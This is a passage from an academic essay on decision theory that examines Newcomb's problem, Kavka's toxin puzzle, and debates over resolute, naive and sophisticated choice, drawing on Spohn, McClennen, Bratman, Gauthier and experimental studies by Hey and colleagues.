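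Viger and colleagues accept that the agent's final choice doesn't put the million in the box or make her the sort of person who gets it. The choice "reveals her nature", possibly even to herself. This is close to Spohn's idea of discovering a commitment, and it again describes a disposition. They argue that she should still take one box because of what would have happened if she had done otherwise. A causal theorist says that a one-boxer who found the million would have left with $1,001,000 if she had taken both boxes, since their contents were fixed. Viger and colleagues say that she would have left with $1,000, because to choose differently she would have had to be different earlier, and the predictor would have noticed. They may be right about what taking both boxes would have shown about her past, but that doesn't give her a way to change her past while she stands at the boxes.

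Viger and colleagues try to strengthen the case with a trapdoor. Suppose that taking the $1,000 first triggers a mechanism that, 99% of the time, drops the million out of reach. Few two-boxers would touch the $1,000, and Viger and colleagues think Newcomb's problem is much closer to this game than two-boxers suppose. But if taking the $1,000 opens the trapdoor, the act causes the loss, so causal decision theory also recommends leaving the money alone. They add that the mechanism might be set in advance according to a forecast. If the forecast alone determined whether the trapdoor opened, this would be Newcomb's problem again.

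### What does the predictor read?

Even a real early decision affects the forecast only if the predictor detects it or something it influences. Viger and colleagues describe a substitute who replaces a sick contestant whom the predictor has already examined. They agree that the substitute should take both boxes, because nothing about her influenced the forecast. Neal's predictor judges players by category, which puts every player in much the same position as the substitute.

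One of his examples has two groups of participants. The predictor has learned from earlier players how often people in each group take one box, and makes some forecasts at random so that he is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers.

| | Larger group | Smaller group |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all participants | 80% | 20% |
| Members who take one box | 5% | 55% |
| Chance that he forecasts one box | 13.9% | 100% |

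He is right about 77% of the one-boxers and 77% of the two-boxers. A participant who knew only this would calculate $770,000 for one box and $231,000 for both. But within each group, the forecast doesn't depend on what the member has decided:

Larger group: $139,000 for one box, $140,000 for both

Smaller group: $1,000,000 for one box, $1,001,000 for both

Deciding on one box the day before the forecast, or a year before, loses $1,000 in either group, unless the decision somehow changes which group she belongs to. In graph form:

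Forecast from a category: background → category → forecast → money; background → decision → choice of boxes → money

This has the structure of Eells's hidden common cause, with the decision on only one of the two paths. If someone from the same group replaced the contestant after the predictor had filled the boxes, the forecast would be just as reliable for the newcomer. Viger and colleagues' own story includes a predictor like this, who asks the second contestant only whether she studies philosophy. That predictor does not base her forecast on any deciding the contestant was doing at the interview.

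There is some evidence that people are predictable in this way. Neal discusses an experiment published in 1992 by the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky, who asked 40 people dozens of questions about games of cooperation and then gave them a version of Newcomb's problem for small stakes. They told the participants that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers. No such program existed, and 65% took one box. Shafir and Tversky later found that a simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are probably too high, because the rule was chosen to fit the same 40 people. But the participants gave those answers before they had heard of the final problem, so the rule can't have detected a decision about it. Evidential theory recommends one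 box at any accuracy above 50.05%, so a predictor could set up a Newcomb problem without reading anyone's decision.

An agent usually doesn't know how the predictor works, but she doesn't need to know much if she can decide before the forecast. Suppose she thinks there is one chance in a hundred that he detects decisions with 90% accuracy, and that otherwise he uses categories her decision can't affect. Deciding early to take one box then raises the probability that the opaque box is full by 0.01 × 0.8, or 0.008. That increase is worth $8,000 to her, and the decision costs her $1,000. She would break even if the chance were one in 800. If she first hears of the game after the forecast, even being certain that he detects decisions doesn't help her.

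Neal thinks that near-perfect accuracy would require a detailed simulation of the participant's thoughts. If anything that functions like a mind is a mind, the simulation would be conscious, and the participant couldn't tell whether she is the original or the simulation. If she is the original, taking one box costs her $1,000. If she is the simulation, taking one box leads the predictor to put the million in the original's box. Assuming that the simulation cares about the original and that both possibilities are equally likely, taking one box gains an expected $499,500, so causal theory recommends it. No early decision is involved, because the simulation goes through the late deliberation before the predictor fills the boxes.

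### Switching a minute too late

Timing can separate a decision from a disposition even when the predictor works by ordinary means. For example, a computer program might choose by causal decision theory until 7:00, then switch to taking one box in every Newcomb problem, and the predictor might have read its code at 6:59.

If he considered only how the code would choose as it stood, he expected two boxes and left the opaque box empty. The program now takes that box and gets nothing. If he worked out what the code would go on to do, he foresaw the switch and put in the million. But what he read was the program's tendency to switch, which it had before it decided anything, and the decision at 7:00 was a later effect of that tendency:

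Code at 6:59 → forecast; code at 6:59 → switch at 7:00 → choice of boxes

The switch did not influence the forecast in either case. A program that judged the switch by its effects would therefore adopt one-boxing only against predictors who look at its code from 7:00 onwards, and would keep taking both boxes against anyone who looked earlier. A predictor who can foresee the switch can also foresee this exception and will leave the box empty, so the exception does not gain the program the extra $1,000 it seems to offer.

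People are in the same position as the program. If someone becomes convinced on Tuesday that she should take one box, her change of mind does not influence a forecast made on Monday. We could say she was committed all along only if we counted being about to change one's mind as having already changed it.

### Finding out that you are a one-boxer

An agent who discovers that she has been committed to one box all along can draw conclusions from that discovery. Pruss (2025), in *An instability in Newcomb one-boxing*, assumes that you have the character of a one-boxer and know it. You then know that the predictor forecast one-boxing and that both boxes contain money, so it is "quite obvious" that you should take both. You also expect that you won't, but Pruss finds nothing odd in that, because people often foresee that they will fail to do the rational thing. If you know instead that you are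 a two-boxer, you know that the opaque box is empty, and taking both is still best. So principles that recommend one-boxing, unlike those that recommend two-boxing, are unstable because learning that you are firmly committed to them gives you a reason to break them.

"Know" is a little strong, since the predictor can make mistakes. But the argument still works if the million is only very likely to be there, because taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more whether or not it is.

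Viger and colleagues had already described a player who tries to profit from this reasoning. She convinces herself that she will take one box, then infers at the last moment that the predictor must also have been convinced, and takes both. They reply that people who do this leave telltale signs, so the predictor foresees the change of heart and leaves out the million. This is a good answer to her, because she was never really a one-boxer. It doesn't answer Pruss, whose one-boxer has a firm character and will leave the $1,000 behind. The million is very probably there, and she would be $1,000 richer if she took both boxes. The reply shows only that nobody can regularly collect the extra money.

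How damaging the argument is depends on what she has discovered. If it is a disposition, it works like the tickle in Eells's argument. It tells her what is probably in the box, and her act then gives her no further evidence about the contents. Learning that she tends to take one box gives her no more reason to do so than learning that she tends to overeat gives her to have another helping. If it is a decision she made before the forecast, she had also ruled out weighing the $1,000 again, though when someone may reopen a settled question is a separate issue. Someone who decided last night to drink the toxin can drink it without deliberating again. Spohn's late-informed agent can't rely on a settled question in the same way, because she discovers her commitment by deliberating in front of the boxes, when the question is still open for her.

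## Is one-boxing in such a model a case of resolute choice?

Someone who decides tonight to drink the toxin, and drinks it tomorrow without reconsidering, behaves like what economists and philosophers call a resolute chooser. The term comes from an older debate about people who foresee that they will want to abandon their plans. Many writers in that debate doubt that resolute choice is rational, or even possible, so it matters whether Spohn's argument for one-boxing relies on it.

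### Three ways to treat a plan

The debate began with a puzzle about saving in Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1955). A man has a fixed stock of goods to consume over several years. He makes the plan that looks best today, but he can revise it later. Strotz showed that even if nothing unexpected happens, the man will usually abandon his plan if he cares less about pleasures the further off they are. He is sure to keep to it only if he discounts at a constant rate, so that each year of delay reduces the weight of a pleasure by the same proportion.

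Suppose he gives full weight to this year's pleasures, a weight of 0.6 to next year's and 0.5 to those of the year after. He owns a bottle of champagne that will give him 10 units of pleasure if he opens it next year, and 13 if he keeps it a year longer:

Seen from today: 0.6 × 10 = 6 for next year, 0.5 × 13 = 6.5 for the year after

Seen from next year: 1 × 10 = 10 for opening it now, 0.6 × 13 = 7.8 for waiting

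Today he plans to wait, but next year he will open the bottle. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, which fall at a constant rate, he would prefer waiting at both times.

Strotz calls the man a spendthrift if he doesn't notice this about himself. If he does notice, he can use a binding device, as Ulysses did, or choose the best plan among those he will actually follow. The economist Peter Hammond later illustrated the problem with an addictive drug, and *Naïve, Resolute or Sophisticated?* (Hey and Lotito, 2007) uses his example to define the three styles of choice. In the example, a man would most like to take the drug for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to start, and the worst outcome is becoming an addict. But once he has started, he will prefer carrying on to stopping.

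A naive agent starts taking a drug, meaning to stop, and becomes an addict. A sophisticated agent realises that he wouldn't stop, so he rules out that plan and never starts. A resolute agent starts and then stops because that was his plan, even though by then he would rather continue.

The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Strotz had already dismissed the idea because he thought it irrational to keep following a plan just because it had once been the best one.

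### The neighbour's harvest

McClennen's argument is pragmatic because it appeals to what resolute people gain. An example that goes back to David Hume makes it easier to follow. Two farmers have crops that ripen at different times. One farmer's neighbour will help with her harvest this week only if he predicts that she will help with his next week, and his predictions are reliable. She would gain 10 from his help and lose 4 by helping him. She is about to move away, so she has no reputation to protect.

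By next week the neighbour will either have helped the farmer or not, and in either case helping him will leave her 4 worse off. If she is sophisticated, she knows she won't help, and the neighbour knows it too, so he stays at home. If she is naive, she sincerely plans to help and expects to come out 6 ahead, but he foresees that she will change her mind, so he doesn't help. If she is resolute, he helps her and she then helps him. A sophisticated farmer could also pay 1 for a contract with a penalty large enough to make her help.

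| | His help | Helping him | Contract | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Sophisticated, with a contract | 10 | −4 | −1 | 5 |
| Resolute | 10 | −4 | 0 | 6 |

The resolute farmer does best by a standard that all of them accept, and McClennen takes such results as evidence that resolute choice is rational. Andreou, in *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice*, adds that binding devices may be "needlessly roundabout" if rational people can resolve to do something and then do it. The contract costs the farmer 1, and she could have had the same benefit for free.

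That assumes the neighbour can recognise resolve as easily as a contract. Suppose he always trusts a contract but recognises a resolute farmer only with probability *h*, and that she will help him only if he has helped her. Her resolve is then worth 6*h*, while the contract is worth 5, so a resolute farmer should still hire the lawyer if *h* is less than five sixths.

The usual reply to McClennen is that his argument supports being resolute but not the act of helping. A shopkeeper might benefit from a violent temper because thieves avoid him, but this doesn't make it rational for him to attack a thief who has already dropped the goods. Likewise, the farmer benefits from being someone who will help, but she gets that benefit before she has to help. McClennen's defenders can answer that she should compare whole courses of action, and that with a reliable neighbour she could never have taken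 his help and then refused hers. The critic says she can do exactly that next week, because he will already have helped. The payoff table can't settle this dispute, since both sides accept every payoff in it and disagree only about whether to assess her possible gains from the standpoint before the neighbour decides or after.

Others doubt that pragmatic arguments can show so much. *Pragmatic Arguments for Rationality Constraints* (2008) argues that they give only conditional advice and don't establish that anything is rational in itself. It also reports that Isaac Levi thinks such arguments have no force when they concern choices made at different times. For the farmer, the conditional advice would be that she had better be resolute if she wants her neighbour's help and can't get a contract. A causal decision theorist can accept that and still think she should stay at home next week.

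Resolute choice may also be impossible. Spohn reports in *Strategic Rationality* that critics find it hard to believe in, because the agent is supposed to carry out the plan "by a sheer act of will". According to *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume II*, McClennen answers that when the agent first deliberates, she adopts a rule that guides her later choices and shapes her later preferences. She also has an incentive to follow the rule later if resolute choice gives the best result for her earlier and later selves together.

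But if adopting the rule makes the farmer prefer to help next week, a sophisticated farmer with the same preferences would help too, and resolute choice would not be a separate style of choosing. If her preferences stay the same, she still needs a reason to act against them, and philosophers of intention such as Michael Bratman and David Gauthier disagree about whether the plan itself provides one.

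### Changed tastes and changed circumstances

Hammond's addict and the farmer both want to abandon a plan, but for different reasons. The addict's tastes have changed, whereas the farmer still wants as much as she can get. Last week, the fact that she was going to help could still get her the neighbour's labour, but now it can't.

In Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, as in the harvest case, the agent's preferences stay the same, and the only change is in what the agent's decision can still influence. The one-boxer prefers more money to less both before and after the forecast, and on both days the toxin drinker dislikes being ill.

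McClennen's argument works better in these cases than in the addict's. After the harvest, the resolute farmer can compare her 6 with the sophisticated farmer's 0, and by her present standards she has done better. When the time comes for the addict to stop, he would rather carry on, so he can't defend stopping by his present standards and has to think that his earlier tastes were better. That may be easy to believe about a drug, but it is harder to believe about Strotz's champagne, where the man only weights the same two years differently at different times. McClennen regards overvaluing the near future in this way as a special case of inconsistency.

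Spohn draws a similar contrast in discussing a Newcomb problem that the agent plays several times. He compares it with eating out of frustration, where the desire for food is the trouble because eating doesn't relieve the frustration. In the repeated Newcomb problem, the agent's beliefs cause the trouble. Looking ahead, she expects her choice in a later round to match that round's forecast. When she reaches that round, she has to treat the forecast as independent of what she does. Her view changes only because time has passed, not because she has been tempted or misinformed, so it is hard to say what is wrong with her later view.

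### One decision or two

The debate about resolute choice usually relies on decision trees, which differ from Spohn's graphs. In a decision tree, each path from start to finish is a complete possible course of events, and the lines between points have no causal meaning. Every act has its own choice point. For the toxin puzzle, the order is:

Tonight: intend to drink or not → scan → tomorrow: drink or not

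A sophisticated agent works backwards. Tomorrow, not drinking will be better whatever the scanner found, so she rules out every plan that ends with drinking and chooses tonight from the rest. A resolute agent chooses the best whole plan tonight and follows it tomorrow, even though not drinking will look better then.

In Spohn's early graph, the only decision comes before the scan, so the agent has no later choice to reason back from. An agent who decides to drink maximises expected utility in the ordinary way and never acts against a later decision. Spohn can therefore recommend the same action as McClennen and still call himself a causal decision theorist.

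One-boxing in such a model looks like resolute choice because the agent adopts the plan that is best at the outset and carries it out. But resolute agents differ from others in what they do at a later choice point, and the graph doesn't have one. A sophisticated agent who accepted the graph would also take one box, since she would follow any plan in it. Whether an agent needs resolve depends on whether the question will still be open when she stands before the boxes. If it will be, she needs resolve to take one box, and the graph leaves out a decision.

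In *Strategic Rationality* Spohn had already noticed that the result depends on how one counts choices. Decision theory doesn't specify how long a single act lasts, so one can always treat a whole course of action as one act, and resolute choice then becomes ordinary choice. He called this "only a formal trick" and admitted that it may seem illegitimate, because we have to look at the detailed tree before we know which acts are advantageous to combine. His 2012 argument is better than the trick, at least for the toxin puzzle, because the billionaire explicitly asks for a decision by midnight, which is a reason to draw a single early decision regardless of which diagram gives the better outcome.

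The harvest is harder to draw this way. Suppose the neighbour is right 90% of the time. The farmer can expect 0.9 × 10 − 4 = 5 if she decides to help him whatever happens, and 0.9 × 6 = 5.4 if she helps only when he has helped her. But this better plan makes her act depend on whether the neighbour came, which she will learn only later, and in Spohn's graphs that takes a second decision node after she learns it.

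Spohn writes in his 2012 paper that he doesn't know the right rule for graphs with several decision nodes and thinks "nobody knows", but he sketches a procedure. The agent finds the best choice at the last decision node, then at the one before it, and so on back to the first, as a sophisticated agent does in a decision tree. But one node may settle a long series of acts, so Spohn thinks that the procedure also contains elements of resolute choice and seems to combine sophisticated and resolute choice.

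The combination doesn't help the farmer. Her last decision comes after the neighbour's visit, when refusing is better by 4. Working backwards, she predicts that she will refuse. The neighbour predicts this too, so she ends up close to the sophisticated farmer's result. Under Spohn's procedure, an agent can be resolute about everything that a single decision covers, but she is sophisticated between one decision and the next. Spohn is right that this doesn't affect his treatment of Newcomb's problem and the toxin puzzle, because each of those graphs has only one decision and one act. But it means that he has brought only part of resolute choice within causal decision theory.

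### Ranking points of view

Spohn has also approached the problem by asking which of an agent's evaluations should count when they conflict. His example in *Strategic Rationality* is a dinner party in the countryside, with good wine. He can take a taxi there and back, or he can drive there and choose at the end of the evening between driving home drunk and taking a taxi. He will evaluate the plans differently once he has been drinking:

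| | Judged sober | Judged drunk |
|---|---|---|
| Taxi both ways | −40 | −40 |
| Drive there, taxi home | −30 | −30 |
| Drive both ways | −50 | −5 |

If he takes his car, he will drive home, because at that point −5 will look better than −30. When he chooses in the afternoon, he could value that outcome at −5, as he will later, or at −50, as he does now. Spohn's rule is to use the best point of view that he could have reached if nothing had made his judgment worse. That is the sober one, so he orders the taxi. In general, the value of an act is

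the sum, over the situations it might lead to, of (the probability of the situation) × (the value, from the better point of view, of what the agent will actually do there).

Learning usually improves an agent's point of view, and forgetting or brainwashing makes it worse. Agents rank their own points of view, and Spohn doesn't claim that the ranking follows an objective standard.

Spohn had worked out a version of this rule by 1978, but he later made much larger claims for it. In *Application for a Koselleck Projekt*, he proposed the ranking as part of a general theory that would resolve the dispute between sophisticated and resolute choice. He complained that existing approaches divide a person into stages that each pursue their own interest, whereas real people try to bring their different points of view together.

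The dinner party suggests that the ranking can't resolve the dispute by itself, because it changes how the guest values his later conduct but not what he will do. By his sober judgment, the best plan is to drive there and take a taxi home, at −30, and a resolute guest would do that. Spohn's rule excludes this plan because the guest knows he won't carry it out. Spohn considers it "beyond dispute" that an agent should count only on what she will later find best.

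Spohn tentatively suggests that an agent who sees she is stuck in a worse point of view should change her utilities to achieve what resolute choice would. Before the toxin scan, she could attach a penalty to not drinking the toxin. If the penalty outweighed the sickness, she would drink it tomorrow because she preferred to, and even a sophisticated agent could plan on that. This is much like a contract with herself, which the billionaire's rules don't forbid. Spohn expects critics to find such changes of utility just as "miraculous" as resolute choice.

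Spohn tries to make them less so by distinguishing between valuing something and being moved to do it. If you judge that you ought to value drinking the toxin more, you already value it more, but you may still not be motivated to drink it. He thinks motivation would follow easily in Newcomb's problem and less easily with the toxin, and that in addiction it might not follow at all.

It is also doubtful that the later point of view is worse in these cases. The agent in front of the boxes is sober and has forgotten nothing, so by Spohn's usual tests her judgment is as good as it was the day before. He regards such situations as traps because following one's later judgment leads to a worse result. But a two-boxer says that the result was worse because of the forecast, and that her judgment about what to do now is sound. We can rank the earlier view higher only if we already think she should choose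 from the earlier position. Spohn applied the idea to the toxin puzzle and to repeated Newcomb problems, but hesitated over a single round, where the forecast's causal independence from the act looked "unshakeable" to him.

### Letting others see that you have decided

In the same application, Spohn says that precommitment "precisely consists in letting the others see that one is determined early on". Strotz used the word for binding devices, which can work in secret, just as the ropes would have held Ulysses whether or not the Sirens knew about them.

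Spohn's description fits the harvest, where the farmer has to be someone who will help and the neighbour has to be able to tell. She gets nothing if she is resolute but he can't see it, and 10 if he mistakenly thinks she will help. If there is a contract, he can read it; otherwise he has to rely on her face and gestures.

The description leaves out a way to make sure of one's later conduct, which Ulysses needed. A contract makes the farmer's help likely by changing what she will prefer next week, and the neighbour can trust it without knowing much about her. If she has only made a decision, he has to judge both what she has decided and whether she tends to stick to her decisions, because showing him that she is determined today helps only if her determination lasts.

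### How many people choose resolutely?

Experiments can test whether people stick to plans without a binding device. Hey and Lotito used choices about risk, in which many people's preferences change as they come closer to an outcome. Such people choose £30 for certain over an 80% chance of £50, but prefer a 20% chance of £50 to a 25% chance of £30. This violates expected utility theory, because the second pair of offers is the first pair with both probabilities divided by four.

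Suppose a person like this can enter a lottery that gives her a 25% chance of reaching the first choice and otherwise pays nothing. Instead, she can take a 25% chance of £31, with £1 if she loses. At the start, her favourite plan is to enter the lottery and, if she reaches the choice, gamble on the £50. A resolute person carries out that plan. A naive person enters the lottery but takes the £30 if she reaches the choice, so whether she wins or loses the lottery, she ends up £1 worse off than if she had taken the alternative. A sophisticated person foresees that she would take the £30, so she takes the alternative at the start.

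Hey and Lotito gave 50 students at the University of York 12 problems built on this pattern. They recorded the students' choices and had them bid in auctions for the right to play each problem, to show how they valued it in advance. They didn't ask the students for their plans, because asking might have prompted them to make some, and they didn't force them to keep to a plan, because that would have bound them. They then worked out which style best fitted each student's 24 choices and bids.

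Hey and Panaccione (2009), in *Myopic, Naive, Resolute or Sophisticated?*, used a simpler task with 71 participants in Rome. In each of 27 problems, a participant divided €40 between Left and Right, knowing the chance that each would be picked. The computer picked a side at random, and she divided the money on that side between two further options. The computer then picked one of those. One problem was chosen for payment, and she kept the money she had put on the final option picked in that problem.

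For a person with a certain attitude to risk, how she divides the money depends on her style. Suppose Left has a 60% chance each time. If she is naive or resolute, she first puts about €25.50 on Left. If Left comes up, the resolute person then puts about €18 of that on the more likely option, as she had planned, while the naive person puts only about €13. A sophisticated person divides the money equally both times. Hey and Panaccione also looked for myopic people, who treat the first division as if it were the last.

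| | Hey and Lotito | Hey and Panaccione |
|---|---|---|
| Resolute | 20 (40%) | 39 (55%) |
| Sophisticated | 5 (10%) | 16 (23%) |
| Naive | 25 (50%) | 9 (13%) |
| Myopic | not included | 7 (10%) |

Both pairs of researchers were surprised by how many people seemed resolute. Hey and Lotito wondered whether requiring students to spend 15 minutes on each set of four problems had encouraged them to settle on a strategy. The classifications are also uncertain. In Rome, no style fitted significantly better than the others for 35 of the 71 participants, though 61% of the remaining 36 were resolute. By contrast, Georgalos (2016) found that in an investment task with unknown probabilities, most people whose choices showed that they cared about not knowing the probabilities were sophisticated, and few were resolute.

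These results count against the view that resolute choice is infeasible because nobody can carry out an earlier plan without a binding device once another act looks better. But the participants had to keep to their plans only for a short time, and doing so required nothing like drinking a toxin. The researchers also inferred the plans from choices and bids, so some of the people they counted as resolute may simply not have reconsidered.

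The experiments don't bear on whether resolute choice is rational. Hey and Panaccione thought a normative analysis "seems impossible" for people whose preferences change, since nobody can say which of those preferences are the true ones. Newcomb's problem doesn't have that difficulty, because the agent wants the same thing throughout. But a two-boxer can accept that most people would keep to a plan of taking one box and still think each of them is giving up $1,000 for nothing.

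## Does adopting a plan give a reason to carry it out?

People often keep to a plan because they never reconsider it. If the plan itself gave them a reason to act, they could reconsider and still carry it out. The toxin puzzle is a hard test of whether plans give such reasons. In the puzzle, you are paid if a scan tonight shows that you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon. By then the scan will be over and the money will be in your account, so tonight's plan is the only thing that could still give you a reason to drink.

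### Why Kavka thinks you can't intend to drink

Levy (2009), in *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle*, sets out Kavka's argument in steps, which come to this:

1. Nothing you do tomorrow afternoon will affect whether you get the million.
2. So you will have no good reason to drink, and the pain will be a substantial reason not to.
3. You can see this tonight.
4. You can't intend to do something if you believe that you will have no good reason to do it and a substantial reason not to.
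5. So you can't form the intention tonight, and you won't get the million.

To support the fourth step, Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act that rests on reasons for the act. It is not like an order that you could simply give yourself at midnight. Kavka's agent tries something of the kind, gritting her teeth and muttering that she will drink the toxin. But a large reward for believing that it is raining won't help you believe it while you can see the sun, and a reward for intending to act won't help you intend to if you can see no reason to act.

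Kavka's agent looks for the sort of evidence that persuades one-boxers in Newcomb's problem. She hopes to find that earlier recipients of the offer won the money if and only if they drank the toxin. Instead, she learns that nobody has had the offer before (or, in an alternative Kavka gives, that past winners drank less often than past losers). Even a perfect correlation would have been little help, because by the afternoon she can check her bank balance, and drinking will then give her no further evidence about whether she won.

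The argument challenges Spohn's early graph, where deciding to drink was worth $8,500 and deciding not to was worth $500. The comparison assumes that the agent can make either decision. If Kavka is right, a rational person who understands the offer can't decide to drink, so the $8,500 isn't available to her.

Rudy-Hiller (2019) reports in *So why can't you intend to drink the toxin?* that philosophers widely agree that ordinary rational people couldn't form the intention to drink the toxin just by making a decision. Levy points out that we can't refute Kavka by showing how profitable the intention would be, since something can be both profitable and impossible. According to Levy, the most popular reply is to reject the second step and argue that drinking would be rational.

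### What plans are for

Michael Bratman's 1987 book *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* argues that people need plans because they have little time, limited information and imperfect powers of reasoning. This doesn't support drinking the toxin. Verbeek (2007), in *Rational Self-Commitment*, illustrates the theory with an academic who decides to attend a conference while he has time to think, and leaves details such as which sessions to attend for later. Once he has the plan, he has to work out how to get there, and he can't go to a faculty meeting on the same day. The plan would be no use for any of this if he reopened the question every morning, so plans have to stay fixed unless something new comes up.

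People usually keep to a plan without ever deciding not to reconsider it. In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman attributes much of the stability of plans to habits, and argues that we should assess these habits partly by their consequences. He restricts the idea to avoid something like "rule-worship", the philosopher J. J. C. Smart's term for obeying a useful rule even when you can see that breaking it would do more good.

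Suppose that reconsidering the conference would take an hour, which the academic values at $50, and that he has a 5% chance of finding a change of plan worth $300. His expected gain is only $15, so he should not reconsider. Reconsidering the toxin takes a moment and is certain to save you a day's sickness, which we earlier counted as a loss of $1,000. The limits that make plans worth having therefore give you no reason to avoid reconsidering whether to drink it.

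Bratman also denies that an intention can create a reason out of nothing. If deciding to do something gave you a reason to do it, you could turn any bad idea into a good one by deciding on it. Philosophers call this *bootstrapping*. Buying a non-refundable ticket to the conference is different from merely deciding to go, because it changes what staying at home would cost.

### Looking back from the end of the plan

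Yet Bratman thinks it can be rational to keep to a plan when another act looks better at the time. Verbeek gives the example of a modern Ulysses who works in an office and walks home past a bar called the Sirens. He would like dinner with Penelope and an early night, but he knows that when his friends call out, he will prefer to join them. So he decides in advance to wave and walk on.

An MIT OpenCourseWare handout compares Bratman's treatment of such cases with sophisticated choice, on which Ulysses will join his friends, and with a strong form of resolute choice. It criticises strong resolution for making Ulysses too much like a machine locked into its programme. All three views share a "linking principle", roughly that you can rationally intend to do something later only if you expect doing it will then be rational. This principle is close to the fourth step of Kavka's argument.

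Bratman's own proposal, which he developed in *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (1998), adds a condition about regret. It has two parts:

If you kept to the plan, you would be glad about it at the plan's end.

If you abandoned the plan, you would regret it at the plan's end.

Ulysses meets both conditions, since tomorrow morning he will be glad if he went home and sorry if he didn't. The toxin drinker meets neither, because at the end of her plan she would have had the same million dollars without being ill for a day. She may well be glad that she intended to drink, because that got her the money, but she has no reason to be glad that she drank.

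In Newcomb's problem, a plan to take one box seems to fail in the same way. If the agent abandons the plan and takes both boxes, she gets the $1,000 as well as whatever was in the opaque box. She would regret that only if she believed that the opaque box would have had more in it if she had left the $1,000. A causal theorist doesn't believe this, though Viger and colleagues do.

Bratman's condition is strongest when the agent's tastes change only temporarily, because she will later favor the plan again. McClennen's pragmatic argument for resolute choice works best when her tastes stay the same.

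Spohn cites Bratman for the gap in time between a decision and its act, and Bratman does accept this part of the early graph. Someone can decide in March to attend a conference in June, and the decision will normally lead them to attend without a second decision. But that person will still have reasons to attend in June. If you decided to drink the toxin, the scanner could detect your decision during the gap, but you would have no reason to drink when the gap was over. Bratman can therefore accept both arrows that lead out of the early decision and still deny that a rational agent who understands the puzzle can decide to drink. Levy counts him as sympathetic to Kavka's argument. To get from Bratman's theory to Spohn's verdict, we would need a further argument that drinking is rational when the time comes, or that the agent can decide to drink without believing that drinking will be rational.

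### Better than never having committed

In *Assure and Threaten*, David Gauthier (1994) tries to supply such an argument, starting from the neighbour's harvest. He supposes that the farmer is a poor liar, who can get help only by sincerely assuring his neighbour that he will help in return. Getting help and then breaking his word would be the most profitable course of action, but the farmer can't choose it, since an assurance he plans to break isn't sincere. The best course he can choose as a whole is to give the assurance and keep it. Gauthier concludes that the farmer has sufficient reason to keep it, because doing so is part of that course.

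Gauthier applies the same reasoning to the toxin. Suppose you could spend the night strapped to a couch with a tube in your mouth and a timer set to release the toxin at eight in the morning. If this were the only way to convince the donor, a million dollars would surely be worth the uncomfortable night. Sleeping in your own bed after simply making up your mind to drink would then be even better. An objector can agree that making up your mind is rational and still deny that drinking is, but her view implies that a rational person has to overcome her own rationality to get the money. Gauthier thinks it "mad not to be the sort of person who would drink the toxin".

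He changed his mind about the limits of this view. In the 1980s he held that if it was rational to commit yourself, given what you knew at the time, it was rational to follow through however badly things turned out. He used this to defend nuclear deterrence. If a threat is very likely to work, making it can be the best choice, and on this view it would then be rational to carry it out even after it had failed to deter.

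By 1994 Gauthier had come to think that when a threat fails, the person who made it learns that making it was a mistake. He imagines sharing a lane with a neighbour who wants to stop helping to maintain it. Gauthier threatens to let the lane fall apart, although he would rather look after it alone than lose it. If the neighbour stops anyway, carrying out the threat would leave Gauthier worse off than if he had never made it. In the most extreme case, which he calls an apocalyptic threat, carrying it out would be disastrous for the person who made it, and Gauthier no longer believed that an earlier calculation could make carrying it out rational.

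His revised test uses the idea of an act that is *intentionally compatible* with what you did before. This means that you could have done the earlier thing while consciously intending the later one. Refusing to help is not compatible with having sincerely promised to help. When an earlier commitment rules out some of your present options in this way, you compare two expectations:

Keeping the commitment: how well your life will go if you choose the best act that is compatible with it

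Never having committed: how well your life would have gone if you had made no such commitment

If the first is at least as good as the second, you should keep the commitment. Otherwise, you should do whatever is now best. Parfit (2001) describes the same revision in terms of dispositions. Gauthier came to think it rational to act on a disposition only if we have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.

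The test still requires people to keep some bad bargains. Suppose you offer $100 for something worth $150 to you, and later realise that the seller would have accepted $50. Paying leaves you $50 better off than if you had made no offer, so you should pay. But if you promise unconditionally to meet someone tomorrow, forgetting that you need the day to prepare for an important interview, you would have been better off promising nothing, so you may break the promise.

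Drinking the toxin passes the test if you have been paid, because a million dollars and a day's illness is better than neither. If the scanner makes a mistake and no money arrives, drinking leaves you worse off than if you had never tried, so you shouldn't drink. What you can sincerely intend tonight is therefore only to drink if the money comes. In Spohn's version, and assuming that the scanner counts this as the right intention, the two plans are worth:

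Drink whatever happens: 0.95 × $10,000 − $1,000 = $8,500

Drink only if paid: 0.95 × ($10,000 − $1,000) = $8,550

The scanner might require an unconditional intention. Gauthier describes the same difficulty in a harvest example, where exchanging help with a neighbour has an 80% chance of benefiting him and a 20% chance of leaving him worse off than no exchange. The exchange looks worthwhile before he knows the outcome, but the only promise he can make is to help if he is lucky, and the neighbour won't accept that. Gauthier's solution is to commit himself to a general practice of making and keeping risky promises. If the practice as a whole has left him better off than he would have been without it, he can rationally keep a promise that turned out badly.

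### What Gauthier's test implies for Newcomb's problem

Gauthier had written about prediction in a 1989 paper, *In the Neighbourhood of the Newcomb-Predictor*. In 1994 he lists it among the works his new argument builds on and in places departs from. If we apply the 1994 test to Newcomb's problem, the answer depends on when the agent made up her mind.

Suppose an agent decided to take one box before a 90% accurate forecast of her choice, and the boxes are still closed. If she keeps to her decision, she can expect $900,000. If she had never committed herself, she would have taken both boxes and could have expected $101,000, so she should take one box. But someone who first hears of the game in front of the boxes has no earlier commitment to keep, so Gauthier recommends whatever act will make her life go best from then on. If she works this out as a causal theorist would, she should take both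 boxes.

Gauthier can therefore support Spohn's verdict on the toxin, and on a one-boxer who actually decided early, but not Spohn's suggestion that a late-informed player may have been committed all along. He also drops the early graph's assumption that the agent decides once and then acts. Gauthier's agent deliberates again in the morning and must exclude any option that conflicts with her earlier intention. Modelling this would require a second decision node with a different choice rule.

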